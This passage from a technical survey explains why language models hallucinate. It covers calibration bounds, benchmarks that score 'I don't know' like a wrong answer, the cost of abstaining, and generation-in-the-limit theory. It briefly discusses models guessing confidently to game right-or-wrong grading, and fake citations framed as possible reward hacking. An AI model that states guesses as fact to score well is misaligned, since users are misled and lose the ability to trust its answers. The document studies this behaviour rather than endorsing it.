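The lookup model that abstains is miscalibrated only because the source includes strangers' birthdays and its output doesn't. Few users would object, since every date it gives is correct and given with certainty. Kalai and colleagues accordingly write that aligned models should be poorly calibrated in this sense. GPT-4 lost calibration during post-training, but OpenAI measured that loss on multiple-choice questions, so it isn't evidence of this kind of miscalibration.

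### Why "inevitable" is a misreading

KDnuggets' *Why Do Language Models Hallucinate?*, a popular summary of the 2025 paper, calls hallucinations inevitable in a heading, but the line below limits the claim to calibrated base models. Kalai and colleagues had given a simple counterexample to the broader claim. A program with a question-and-answer database and a calculator could give the chemical symbol for gold, work out 3 + 8, and reply "I don't know" to everything else.

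In their preprint, Kalai and colleagues call hallucinations "inevitable only for base models". Even this is a little too strong, because there are exceptions, such as an exact copy of the source or a base model asked only about national capitals.

Some proofs that hallucination is inevitable rely on computability instead of statistics. Yona and colleagues cite two papers that use the halting problem and related arguments to show that no computable model can learn every true answer. Any model will therefore fail on some questions, but a model that declines to answer them doesn't state a falsehood. These results make hallucination inevitable only if "I don't know" counts as a hallucination.

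The database program shows that not every model has to hallucinate, but it is hardly a language model, so it doesn't show that a broadly useful model can avoid hallucination. Pretraining won't produce the lookup model that abstains, because that model gives no probability to some birthdays the source states, which makes its cross-entropy loss infinite. If it instead reserved 1% of its probability for dates, spread evenly, its loss on each missing birthday would be 10.5, compared with 5.9 for even guessing. A developer who wants a model that abstains has to train for something other than matching the text.

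### More "I don't know" in the training text

It might seem enough to add abstentions to the training text. Kalai and colleagues call this a natural conjecture, but it fails because a model that matches its source abstains only as often as the source does, even on questions that the training text leaves unanswered. Its error rate is then close to

Σ μ(c) × α(c)

where the sum is over the questions that the training text leaves unanswered, μ(c) is how often question c comes up, and α(c) is how often the source answers it.

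Suppose a developer adds 100 million "I don't know" examples, spread over people in the same proportions, to the 100 million birthday statements in the opening example. The singleton rate falls from 20% to 10%, because the number of singletons stays the same while the number of examples doubles. A model that matches this text declines half of the questions, answers 40% correctly and gets about 10% wrong. It is still wrong on about 20% of the questions it answers. The added abstentions lower the error rate only by making the model answer less often about everyone, including people whose birthdays it could give correctly.

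Replacing answers with abstentions in the training data can raise a model's error rate. If the data contains five million answered questions about a million people, each equally likely to come up, the missing mass is 0.7%. If a developer replaced 80% of those answers, chosen at random, with "I don't know", only a million answers would remain and about 37% of people would have none. The model would answer 20% of the questions about those people, almost always wrongly, so its error rate would rise to about 7.4%.

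Abstentions help if they are mostly about facts the model will lack. Training text can't easily supply such abstentions, because people write "I don't know" according to their own knowledge, not the model's. Yona and colleagues describe a similar problem in fine-tuning. A developer can label some questions "I don't know", but the labels stay fixed while the model's knowledge changes during training. Giving that label to a question the model can answer teaches it to express uncertainty it doesn't have.

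### Guessing under right-or-wrong grading

On 11 November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none said it didn't know or asked for more context. These models had been through post-training, so such errors no longer followed from the theorems.

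Kalai and colleagues blame the tests mentioned earlier, which give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. If a correct answer earns one point, a model's best guess earns q points on average, where q is its probability of being right. Some answer must have a positive chance of being right, so abstaining is never optimal. On a thousand questions about strangers' birthdays, a model that guesses gains about three points and states about 997 falsehoods.

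This result is about the best strategy for a test-taker and doesn't show that training makes models follow it. Kalai and colleagues argue that training does so indirectly, because developers use test scores to choose their data, architectures and algorithms. They don't measure how strong this effect is.

They do give a clear example of a test that favours the less reliable model. Two of OpenAI's smaller models performed as follows on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

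| Model and instruction | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Given only the question, o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini but makes almost four times as many errors. Deducting as little as a tenth of a point for each wrong answer would reverse the ranking. When both models are instructed to guess, GPT-5-mini is more accurate, so its lower score in the question-only test came from abstaining, not from being less able to answer the questions. Its extra guesses added only about one correct answer for every ten errors.

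### Ten benchmarks from 2025

To see how common this kind of grading is, Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks in June 2025. Most came from two popular leaderboards, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, and the others were SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam.

Nine of the ten benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know". They cover exam questions (GPQA, MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam), mathematics (Omni-MATH and the hardest level of MATH), reasoning puzzles (BBH and MuSR), following instructions (IFEval) and software repair (SWE-bench). The exception is WildBench, in which a language model grades responses to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Even there, "I don't know" might earn only 3 or 4 points because it doesn't help the user, while a fair response containing hallucinations can earn 5 or 6.

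Several of these benchmarks also use language models as graders. These graders sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct, which further rewards guessing over abstaining.

Ten benchmarks is a small sample, and Kalai and colleagues chose them for their influence. HELM as a whole contains hundreds of tests, some of which accept "I don't know". But the argument is about the scores that developers compete on, so the influential benchmarks are the right ones to examine. For the same reason, adding another hallucination test would change little if all the others still rewarded guessing.

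Humanity's Last Exam also reports a calibration error, based on the confidence that models state in their answers. Kalai and colleagues explain why this can't be used to measure hallucination. A model that always states 0% confidence gets a perfect calibration score if it is always wrong and the worst possible score if it is always right.

### Stating the penalty

Kalai and colleagues propose that existing benchmarks deduct points for wrong answers and announce the deduction in the question. The instructions would give a confidence target t and tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model is right with probability q, answering earns on average

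q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive exactly when q is greater than t, so the best strategy is to follow the instructions.

The penalty is 1 point for a target of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. The September 2025 preprint misprints the penalty for 75% as 2, and the *Nature* version corrects it. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a target of 67%, so a model that was 70% sure could gain a tenth of a point on average by answering instead of abstaining as instructed.

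India's JEE, NEET and GATE exams have penalised wrong answers, as did earlier versions of the American SAT and GRE. Most earlier research on hallucination also applied penalties, but without telling the model. Kalai and colleagues want the penalty stated because no single value suits every use. A made-up acronym, for example, does less harm than a made-up weight limit for a lift. If the penalty were unstated, a model that often abstains would score best at some values and one that rarely abstains at others. Stating the penalty lets the same model adjust to each value. They call this behavioural calibration, and it can be checked by comparing a model's rates of correct and wrong answers at different penalties.

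Users rarely state a confidence target, so a benchmark that states one is less realistic. A model could learn to abstain when a question mentions a penalty but keep guessing in ordinary conversation. Grading answers only as correct, wrong or "I don't know" also ignores hedging, partial answers and the size of errors, which matter more in a biography than in a question about a date.

### A test on four larger models

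In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested whether grading affects the case for a simple method of reducing hallucination. A model answers each SimpleQA question twice and then judges whether its two answers agree. It gives the first answer if they do and abstains otherwise. They report scores with no penalty for wrong answers and with a penalty of one point for each, so the difference between the two scores is the error rate. The table gives the resulting percentages, which may be off by about one point because of rounding.

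| Model | Question only: correct / wrong / declined | With the consistency check: correct / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 / 28 / 1 | 61 / 9 / 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 / 44 / 7 | 42 / 14 / 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 / 47 / 4 | 36 / 15 / 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 / 30 / 33 | 34 / 20 / 46 |

The check removed about two thirds of the errors in three models and a third in Claude, which already abstained often. It also lowered the accuracy of all four, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

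When the question stated the scoring, the method improved all four models' scores at each penalty from 0 to 9. Abstaining makes no sense at a penalty of zero, so the researchers had the model choose the better of its two answers instead, and the improvement there doesn't come from abstention. The method also raised all four scores when the researchers applied a one-point penalty without announcing it. Most of the case for abstaining therefore comes from the penalty itself. Announcing the penalty has the narrower benefit of letting a cautious model still show how much it can answer correctly.

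Announcing the penalty changed the models' behaviour without further training. With a penalty of one point, Grok's average score rose from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. But the models adjusted far too little for larger penalties. At 3 and 9 points, without the consistency check, all four models scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question.

Other results from 2026 show how much models differ in their willingness to guess. AA-Omniscience is a factual test from Artificial Analysis, and its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right. The blog Live in the Future lists rates of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly, so it was wrong on about 37% of all questions and declined at most about 6%. A blog is a weak source, but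 the pattern fits the SimpleQA results, in which Claude also abstained much more than its competitors.

### What abstaining costs

The lookup model loses nothing by abstaining, because it can check exactly which birthdays it has seen. A neural network has only an imperfect signal of which answers are right. If a calibrated model is 60% confident in each of a hundred answers, it has to withhold all hundred, including the 60 correct ones, to avoid the 40 errors.

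To abstain without losing many correct answers, a model must therefore be calibrated and also distinguish well between its correct and wrong answers. Yona and colleagues estimated that a model that is wrong on 25% of questions would have to discard 52% of its correct answers to reduce that rate to 5% by abstaining when confidence is low, even with nearly perfect calibration.

That figure comes from a simulation, not a tested model. Yona and colleagues generated 25,000 artificial confidence scores, drawing the scores for correct and wrong answers from two overlapping distributions. They chose the distributions to resemble the results for real models in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, then adjusted the scores to be almost perfectly calibrated. A correct answer had a higher score than a wrong one 71% of the time.

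The paper's distributions imply that the model would discard about 54% of its correct answers, which is consistent with the reported figure. But the 5% is a share of all questions, including those the model declines. The model would answer about 36% of questions correctly and 5% wrongly, so roughly one in eight of its answers would still be wrong. For only 5% of its answers to be wrong, it would have to discard about 97% of its correct answers.

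A model loses fewer correct answers by abstaining when it is better at telling them from wrong ones. According to Yona and colleagues, cutting errors from 25% to 5% means withholding about 28% of correct answers if correct answers score higher than wrong ones 85% of the time, which is near the top of the range in earlier measurements. The loss falls below 5% only if correct answers score higher at least 95% of the time.

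The consistency check removed fewer correct answers than the simulation would predict. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 each lost about 14% of their correct answers while removing 68% of their errors, and Grok lost about 27% for the same reduction. In the simulation, removing that share of errors also removes about 38% of correct answers. These models therefore seem to separate right from wrong answers better than the artificial scores do, at least on SimpleQA. The losses are still substantial, and the check also requires each model to answer every question twice.

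Yona and colleagues conclude that hallucinations persist partly because models can't recognise their own errors well enough, and developers don't want models to withhold many correct answers to avoid those errors. This explanation differs from bad incentives, and it limits what a change in grading could achieve. They cite a study in which OpenAI researchers trained models to confess misbehaviour, which worked for deliberate violations but didn't carry over to hallucinations.

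GPT-5-mini's results support both explanations. It declined 63% of the SimpleQA questions, compared with 3% for o4-mini, so a developer can change how often a model guesses without changing much about what it knows. Yet more than half of the answers GPT-5-mini gave were wrong. Better grading might have made it decline more of the questions it got wrong, but it would also have declined more questions it could answer.

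It is unsettled whether there is a limit to how well models can discriminate between truth and error. Yona and colleagues conjecture that models can't do so perfectly, but they acknowledge the opposing view that networks do represent which statements are true and that researchers need better ways to extract this information. They therefore recommend that anyone who claims to have reduced hallucination plot correct answers against errors at every level of abstention. A single pair of numbers can't show whether a method improves discrimination or only makes the model decline to answer more often.

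### Hedging instead of abstaining

A model could also give its best guess and add that it is unsure. Yona and colleagues propose counting an error as a hallucination only if the model states it confidently. The model in the earlier example could then give all hundred answers, including the 60 correct ones, without hallucinating if it marked them as uncertain.

The wording would have to match the model's actual uncertainty about each answer. Yona and colleagues measure that uncertainty by asking the same question repeatedly and counting how many of the replies contradict the answer. They then compare this measure with how confident the answer sounds to a reader. On their scale, 1 is a perfect match, and a model whose wording had no connection to its uncertainty would score 0.5. Current models mostly score between 0.5 and 0.7.

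This approach would help with a model that spreads its guesses over the year, since its answers would vary and it would have to express uncertainty. It would not help with a model that repeats one wrong date for each stranger. Those answers are consistent, so this measure allows the model to state the false date with full confidence. Yona and colleagues call such errors honest mistakes and expect only better knowledge to remove them.

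## Must a generator give up variety to avoid falsehoods?

A model can avoid falsehoods by abstaining, which means stating fewer facts, or by only repeating its training text, which means stating nothing new. The theorems so far can't show whether every way of avoiding falsehoods reduces variety, because most of them assume calibration. A second line of theory, which doesn't assume calibration, treats the truth as a set of valid texts and studies how much of that set a program can produce without ever producing a text outside it.

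### A game against an adversary

*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) describes the problem as a game between an adversary and a generator. A "language" here is any infinite set of strings, such as all grammatical English sentences or all true statements about some subject. Both players know a possibly infinite list of candidate languages. The adversary secretly picks one, the target K, and shows its strings one at a time, in any order, as long as every string in K eventually appears. After each one, the generator outputs a string that the adversary hasn't shown yet. Nobody tells the generator whether its string is in K.

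The generator succeeds if, after some step, everything it outputs belongs to K. Kleinberg and Mullainathan call this generation in the limit. This definition allows any finite number of errors at the start.

The game is a variation on one that Mark Gold introduced in 1967, in which the player has to name the target language. The player identifies the language in the limit if its guesses are correct from some step onward. Gold showed that this is impossible even for some simple collections of languages. In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out exactly which collections allow it, and few interesting infinite ones do.

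Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that generation, by contrast, is possible for every countable collection of languages, meaning any collection whose members can be arranged in a list. This includes every family of languages with finite descriptions, such as those defined by grammars of a certain kind.

### The integers from −n upward

*Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (Charikar and Pabbaraju, 2024) gives an example in which the strings are integers. For each integer n, the language Lₙ contains −n and every integer above it, so L₃ is −3, −2, −1, 0, 1 and so on. The collection of languages also includes ℤ, the set of all integers.

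Generating from the target is easy. If the largest number so far is 12, then 13 is valid, because every candidate that contains 12 also contains 13. A generator that always outputs one more than the largest number so far never makes an error, and it doesn't need the value of n.

Identifying the target is impossible. The adversary begins with 0, 1, 2 and so on. The player must guess L₀ at some point, because if the adversary continued this way forever, the target would be L₀. As soon as the player guesses L₀, the adversary shows −1 and counts upward again until the player guesses L₁, then shows −2, and so on. If the player ever fails to make the next guess, the adversary keeps counting forever and the player loses. Otherwise the adversary ends up showing every integer, so the target is ℤ, but the player has guessed something else infinitely often.

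The same adversary defeats a generator that tries to cover the whole target. Suppose we pause the game after each step and look at the set of everything the generator could output from then on. If the target is L₀, this set must eventually exclude all negative numbers. The adversary then shows −1 and waits until the set includes nothing below −1, and so on. The adversary again ends up showing every integer, but at infinitely many steps the generator's set leaves out infinitely many of them.

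If the smallest number so far is −5, the examples don't show whether −6 is valid. The generator risks producing a falsehood if it includes −6 and leaving out a truth if it doesn't. More examples may settle the question for −6, but the same question will then arise for a lower number.

### How a generator can succeed without knowing the target

A simple strategy is to generate from the first candidate on the list that contains everything shown so far. This fails if ℤ is first and the target is L₃. Every string in L₃ is also in ℤ, so the generator never rules out ℤ and may keep producing numbers below −3.

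Kleinberg and Mullainathan therefore design their generator to favor smaller candidates. They call a candidate critical if it contains all the strings shown so far and is a subset of every earlier candidate on the list that also contains them. The true language K eventually becomes critical and stays so, because only finitely many candidates come before it, and each one that doesn't contain all of K is eventually ruled out when the adversary shows a string it lacks.

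By definition, each critical language contains all later critical languages. At step t, the generator generates from the last critical language among the first t candidates. Once K is critical and among those candidates, this language is either K or a subset of K, so every output is valid. The generator cannot detect when this has happened, so it keeps moving down the list.

This caution can greatly reduce variety. Suppose the first candidate is the set of all positive whole numbers and the later candidates are B₂, B₃ and so on, where Bₘ contains the numbers from 1 to m and all multiples of 2^m. The target is the first candidate, and the adversary counts up from 1. After m numbers, the last critical language among the first m candidates is Bₘ, and its smallest unseen member is 2^m. The generator outputs 1,024 after seeing ten numbers and 1,048,576 after seeing twenty. All its outputs are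 valid, but they are all powers of two, which make up a vanishing share of the whole numbers.

Image-generation researchers use the term "mode collapse" for this kind of failure, in which a model's outputs shrink to a small part of the valid range. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compared the early phase of their algorithm, when it may generate from too large a set, to hallucination, and the later phase to mode collapse. They left open whether a better algorithm could avoid both.

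### No errors and nothing left out

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, answered this question for the strictest definition of breadth. In their main setting, the training data is drawn independently from a distribution that gives every string in K nonzero probability. They call a generator consistent if every string it can output is an unseen string from K, and say that it has breadth if it can output all such strings. A training method achieves both if the probability that it produces such a generator approaches 1 as the training data grows.

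They proved that no such method exists for any collection that isn't identifiable in Gold's sense. Their proof covers all generators for which a program can decide whether a given string is a possible output. Models that produce one token at a time qualify, because the program can check token by token whether the model could produce the string. The model may do any finite amount of computation per token, so a different network design wouldn't avoid the result.

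The main idea of the proof is that a consistent generator with breadth could be used to identify the target, K, which is impossible for these collections. Anyone could test more and more strings to see whether the generator can produce them, add the training strings to those it can, and pick the first candidate on the list that agrees with all the results. Every wrong candidate before K disagrees with K about some string, so the tests eventually rule it out and the procedure settles on K. The random setting needs a further step, because random data might be easier to learn from than an adversary's list. Kalavasis and colleagues show that a collection that can't be identified from an adversary's list can't be identified reliably from random draws either.

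When breadth is not required, by contrast, every countable collection has a method that produces a consistent generator, with a probability of failure that falls exponentially as the data grows, at a speed that depends on the source.

Consistency and breadth are both strict requirements. A generator isn't consistent if it produces even one falsehood in a trillion outputs, and it doesn't have breadth if there is any truth it can't produce. A typical language model gives every string some positive probability, so it has breadth but isn't consistent. The theorem doesn't show how often such a model would state a falsehood.

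### Leaving out finitely many strings

A follow-up by Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), *On Characterizations for Language Generation*, removed the restriction on generators. It showed that exact breadth without errors is possible for a countable collection if and only if the collection satisfies Angluin's condition for identification. The condition requires every language L in the collection to have a finite set of strings, called a tell-tale, that is not contained in any smaller language in the collection that lies within L. In the integer example, ℤ has no tell-tale, because any finite set whose smallest number is −n also fits inside Lₙ.

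Approximate breadth allows a generator to leave out any finite number of valid strings, which helps with another of Charikar and Pabbaraju's examples, where the target is either all the integers or all but one. Exact breadth is impossible because a number that hasn't appeared yet might be the missing one. But at step t, a generator can use all the integers except those from −t to t. Once t is large enough, any missing integer is in the excluded range, so the generator makes no more errors and leaves out only finitely many valid numbers.

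The same method fails for the integers from −n upward, because all the numbers below the smallest one seen are in doubt, and there are infinitely many of them. Kalavasis and colleagues showed that a collection allows approximate breadth exactly when it meets a weaker form of Angluin's condition. In this form, a smaller language may contain the tell-tale only if it lacks finitely many strings of the larger one. Even the regular languages, a basic family in computer science, don't meet this weaker condition.

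The generator that excludes the numbers from −t to t also never stops changing, because the excluded range keeps growing. If a generator must eventually stop changing, as a finished model does, approximate breadth becomes exactly as hard as identification. Charikar and Pabbaraju use a slightly different definition, exhaustive generation, which also counts strings that the generator produced earlier. They proved that no generator, even one that keeps changing, can achieve this for the integers from −n upward either.

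### Covering half of the language

These impossibility results all concern generators that leave out at most finitely many strings. Much less coverage may be enough in practice. In *Density Measures for Language Generation*, Kleinberg and Wei (2025) list the strings of K in a fixed order and measure what share of the first N the generator ever outputs. The lower density is the limit inferior of this share as N grows, which is roughly the lowest level the share keeps returning to.

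No generator can guarantee a lower density above 1/2, even if it knows the target. The adversary can always show the first string on the list that neither side has used, and so take at least half of the first N strings before the generator can. This limit comes from the rules of the game, not from uncertainty about the truth. As Kleinberg and Wei note in later work, the limit would be 3/4 if the generator could output three strings for each one it saw.

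Kleinberg and Wei first found a generator that eventually stops making errors and always reaches a lower density of at least 1/8. Later that year, their *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025) raised this bound to 1/2, the best possible, for every countable collection. The collapse to powers of two was therefore a fault of one algorithm. In that example, a better algorithm would eventually stop making errors and still cover at least half of the whole numbers.

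To do this, the generator has to keep returning to larger candidates without too often choosing one that is too large. Kleinberg and Wei also studied generators that name a language at each step and, from some point on, name only subsets of K. In the example with the powers of two, the adversary can show the numbers from 1 to m and then only multiples of 2^m, until the generator names a subset of Bₘ. Repeating this with ever larger m forces the generator to name sparser and sparser languages. Kleinberg and Wei showed that the generator can still name K itself infinitely often. Its guesses then move between K and very sparse subsets of K, but the outputs that accumulate over time can still be dense.

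The second 2025 paper also drops the requirement that the adversary eventually show every string. This is closer to real training text, which omits many facts entirely. If the adversary shows only part of K, the generator can still avoid errors in the limit and reach at least half the lower density of that part. For example, if the part shown has a lower density of 40%, the generator can reach a lower density of at least 20%.

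### Gaps that an average hides

A generator can cover half of a language and still miss long stretches of it. Suppose it produces every second whole number, except that it skips a stretch of ten numbers after 10^10, twenty after 10^20, and so on. Its lower density is still 1/2 because the gaps are rare, but they grow without limit. If nearby strings are similar, such a gap could be a topic or style that the generator never produces.

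Lower Banach density measures this by the coverage of the worst-covered large region, wherever it is. In the example, this density is zero. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) shows that breadth and validity conflict again under this measure. For some countable collections, any generator that eventually stops making errors must leave large regions almost empty.

Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, calculated the best achievable value for every target when the strings lie along a line. This value can be anything from 0 to 1/2, depending on the collection, and a single generator can reach it for all targets at once.

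This is no longer true when strings are points in a space of two or more dimensions, which is how language models usually represent text. A generator that does as well as possible on one target may have to do worse on another, so its designer must choose which targets matter more. Some long, thin regions also contain so few valid strings for their size that they can reduce the guaranteed local density to zero, even if the generator knows the target. When Kleinberg and Wei compare targets, they therefore exclude regions that are too sparse.

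### Examples of what is false

In all these games, the generator sees only valid strings. Gold showed that identification becomes possible for every countable collection if the adversary instead goes through all strings and correctly labels each one as valid or invalid. The player guesses the first candidate on the list that agrees with all the labels so far. Every wrong candidate before the target eventually disagrees with a label, so the player settles on the target. In the integer example, if −3 is valid and −4 isn't, the target must be L₃. A generator that has identified the target can then produce all of it without errors.

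Kalavasis and colleagues take this as theoretical support for post-training with human feedback, which gives a model examples of bad outputs as well as good ones. The support is fairly loose because Gold's player eventually receives a correct label for every string, while human graders see a small selection of outputs and make mistakes. How much a negative example helps also depends on the kind of fact. A single label can settle the integer example because the candidates follow a simple pattern, but learning that a stranger's birthday isn't 3 July still leaves 364 dates.

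### Allowing errors to continue

Real models never stop making errors, so Kalavasis and colleagues also asked how much of the truth a generator must miss if it is allowed to hallucinate at a given rate. In *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) studied a related question in Kleinberg and Mullainathan's game. They allowed infinitely many errors but limited the share of steps with errors.

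For countable collections, letting a generator keep making errors doesn't improve the lower density it can guarantee, because an error-free generator already reaches 1/2 and the adversary can prevent any generator from exceeding that. Panigrahi and colleagues therefore turned to uncountable collections, which contain too many languages to arrange in a list.

Their first example uses a tree in which every node has two children. The top node holds one string, each node on the second level holds two, each on the third holds three, and so on. Each language consists of all the strings along one endless path down from the top. When the adversary shows a string from some node, the node's other strings must be valid too, so the generator can safely output them. It has to guess only after the adversary has shown all the strings of a node, and the adversary can then continue down whichever branch makes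 the guess wrong.

The generator therefore makes infinitely many errors, which no generator can avoid, but its long-run error rate is zero. The first 100 nodes on a path hold 5,050 strings, so the generator makes at most 100 errors in 5,050 steps, or about 2%. Over the first 1,000 nodes, the error rate is at most about 0.2%.

If every node held four strings instead, the adversary could force an error at one step in four, and the generator's same strategy would err no more often than that. Panigrahi and colleagues use more elaborate trees to show that for every β above 0 and up to 1, some collection allows a long-run error rate of β but nothing lower. The rate is 1 for the collection of all infinite sets of whole numbers. At every step, the adversary can show a number larger than any that either side has used, so the generator never outputs a valid new string.

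Allowing errors doesn't always let a generator cover more of the target, either. Panigrahi and colleagues found a collection for which a generator can avoid errors in the limit but covers a vanishing share of the target, and no generator can guarantee more coverage, however often it errs. They also showed that for any density α up to 1/2 and any positive error rate β, there is a collection for which a generator can achieve both, but no generator can guarantee a density above α, whatever its error rate, or an error rate below β, whatever its density.

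The error rate in these results is the share of steps at which the generator outputs a false string, and the generator may repeat strings. If it repeatedly outputs a new true string 99 times and then a new false string once, only 1% of its steps are errors, but half of its distinct strings are false. Panigrahi and colleagues proved similar results for generators that never repeat a string, for which the share of steps that are errors equals the share of distinct strings that are false.

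These results show that reducing errors doesn't always require giving up breadth, but they depend on collections built for the purpose. They don't provide an estimate for any actual language model.

### How the two theories differ

| | Calibration bounds | Generation in the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Data | A finite random sample | An endless list in any order, or ever more random draws |
| Prior knowledge | At full strength, nothing that makes some unseen statements much likelier to be true | A list of candidates that includes the truth |
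| Error | The share of output that is false | In the basic game, any false output after some step |
| What conflicts with avoiding errors | Matching the source's probabilities | Covering all, or nearly all, valid strings |
| Guarantee | A minimum error rate for a given sample | Whether errors can ever stop, usually without a deadline |

Both theories use a generator to classify texts as valid or invalid. Kalai and colleagues check whether the model gives a text more than a certain probability, while Kalavasis and colleagues check whether it can produce the text at all. But a result in one theory doesn't carry over to the other.

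The birthday example shows this in one direction. There are finitely many people and dates, so the set of true birthdays is finite, and Gold showed that any collection of finite languages is identifiable. The player guesses that the true statements are exactly those it has seen so far, which is correct once all of them have appeared. Birthdays are therefore no lasting obstacle in the theory of generation in the limit. Yet in the earlier example with 100 million statements, a calibrated model gets almost 20% of birthdays wrong. If the source stayed the same and the text kept growing, the missing mass would shrink towards zero, and the calibration bound with it.

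The integers from −n upward show the reverse. If we cut them off at a million in each direction, L₃ contains slightly more valid numbers than invalid ones, so the 2025 bound subtracts more than 1 and guarantees nothing. But in the full, infinite example, no amount of data produces a generator that is both free of errors and fully broad. That obstacle arises only because the example is infinite. Any real system has a maximum text length, so there are only finitely many possible languages. Every finite collection is identifiable, though identifying the right language could take far more data than is available.

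Kleinberg and Mullainathan's positive result doesn't contradict the calibration bounds either. A generator that always outputs the next larger integer is badly miscalibrated for almost any source. Everything it outputs is new, so its innovation rate is 100%, yet none of its outputs are false. Das and Srivastava's theorem that nearly all innovation is false doesn't apply because the unseen integers aren't arbitrary. In the generator's list of candidates, every candidate that contains 12 also contains 13.

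No such list is available for facts that follow no pattern. The closest match in this theory is the collection of all infinite sets of whole numbers, where any of these sets could be the set of true statements, and knowing that one statement is true doesn't help predict whether another is. In both theories, whether a generator can avoid falsehoods while saying new things depends on how much it can infer about unseen statements from the ones it has seen.

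## How much of the hallucination seen in real models do the bounds explain?

Testing the bounds numerically requires three measurements of the same base model on the same type of fact: the singleton rate in its training text, its miscalibration over meanings (δ), and its error rate. Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in a corpus appear only once and δ is 0.05. Leaving aside the sampling correction, the 2025 theorem then implies an error rate of at least about 14%. If the model got 40% of birthdays wrong, the theorem would account for roughly a third of its errors.

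Most of the available error rates describe chatbots after post-training. The evidence on miscalibration is partial. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* tested whether base models are calibrated over the meanings of their answers, but only for each model's most common answer, which isn't enough to calculate δ.

The singleton rate of real pretraining data is the largest unknown. A published count of singletons for any type of fact in an open pretraining corpus is hard to find, though one may exist. Miao and Kearns chose the singleton rates of their synthetic training sets, and Uzunoglu and colleagues did the same for materials and DNA. Those experiments show how a model responds to a given rate, but not how many birthdays or book titles appear only once in a web-sized corpus.

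Researchers should be able to count how often facts appear in the training data of at least some models, such as OLMo 2, whose data the Allen Institute for AI released. But they would have to recognise the same fact in many different wordings and decide which copies are independent. Until somebody does this, the evidence on how much hallucination the bounds explain is indirect, and much of it concerns errors that the bounds don't seem to explain.

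### Invented references

Invented references are the hardest hallucinations to explain with the singleton bound, and they were among the first to cause public trouble. Kalai and Vempala mention a court case in which lawyers were fined $5,000 for submitting research that cited nonexistent cases.

Kalai and Vempala don't think their theorem explains invented references. They expect nearly every publication to appear several times in a large corpus, so the missing mass of references should be small, and calibration would not require a model to invent many.

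They argue this but don't support it with a count. The claim is plausible for references as they occur in text, because most mentions are of well-known works, even if many other works appear only once. It is less reassuring for someone who asks a chatbot for sources on an obscure subject, because that question is mainly about rarely mentioned works.

Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as an alternative explanation. A model may have far more parameters than there are articles, but those parameters also have to store everything else the model has learned. If limited capacity is the cause, letting the model consult a database of references should help, even if the database is built entirely from its training text.

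Access to a database doesn't eliminate hallucination. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, cites earlier studies that found fabrication in 55% of GPT-3.5's academic references and 18% of GPT-4's. Commercial legal research tools, which search a database of cases before answering, still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. These figures don't refute the capacity explanation, because a search can return the wrong case, but they suggest it is incomplete.

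### Errors from limited memory

The strongest theoretical result on limited memory is Guo and Li's theorem about telling random facts from falsehoods. It covers a model that accepts a share α of the facts and a share β of the falsehoods. When facts are very rare among plausible statements, the smallest possible memory per fact, in bits, is

α × log₂(α/β) + (1 − α) × log₂((1 − α)/(1 − β))

No method can use fewer bits, and some methods come arbitrarily close to this minimum. If the model accepts every fact, the formula reduces to the log₂(1/β) bits given earlier. The table shows what a model can achieve with 10 bits per fact when falsehoods outnumber facts a million to one.

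| Facts accepted | Falsehoods accepted | False statements accepted for each true one |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 1,024 | 977 |
| 90% | 1 in 3,200 | 350 |
| 50% | 1 in 4.2 million | 0.5 |

Forgetting half of the facts would therefore remove nearly all the false acceptances, but a third of the statements the model accepted would still be false. A model that accepted no falsehoods would need ever more memory as the number of plausible falsehoods grew, unless it also rejected every fact.

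Training doesn't necessarily lead to this compromise. As explained earlier, a model with limited memory minimizes logarithmic loss by giving some falsehoods the same high score as the facts. Any confidence threshold that excludes those falsehoods also excludes all the facts, so abstaining when unsure wouldn't prevent these confident errors.

*Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) derives essentially the same limit and then considers facts that compete with rules for memory. A model with 10 bits per fact has to accept at least one falsehood in 1,024 if it uses all ten for facts, and at least one in 128 if it uses three of them for rules.

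This was tested on transformers trained from scratch on an invented network of relationships. Some relationships were arbitrary, and others followed from rules, just as a father's mother is a grandmother. The training set contained every arbitrary fact. At a fixed model size, models accepted more false statements about the arbitrary relationships as the number of rules rose from 16 to 256 to 6,400. The increase was smaller in larger models. The experiment didn't measure how much memory each kind of knowledge occupied, so it supports the theory only qualitatively.

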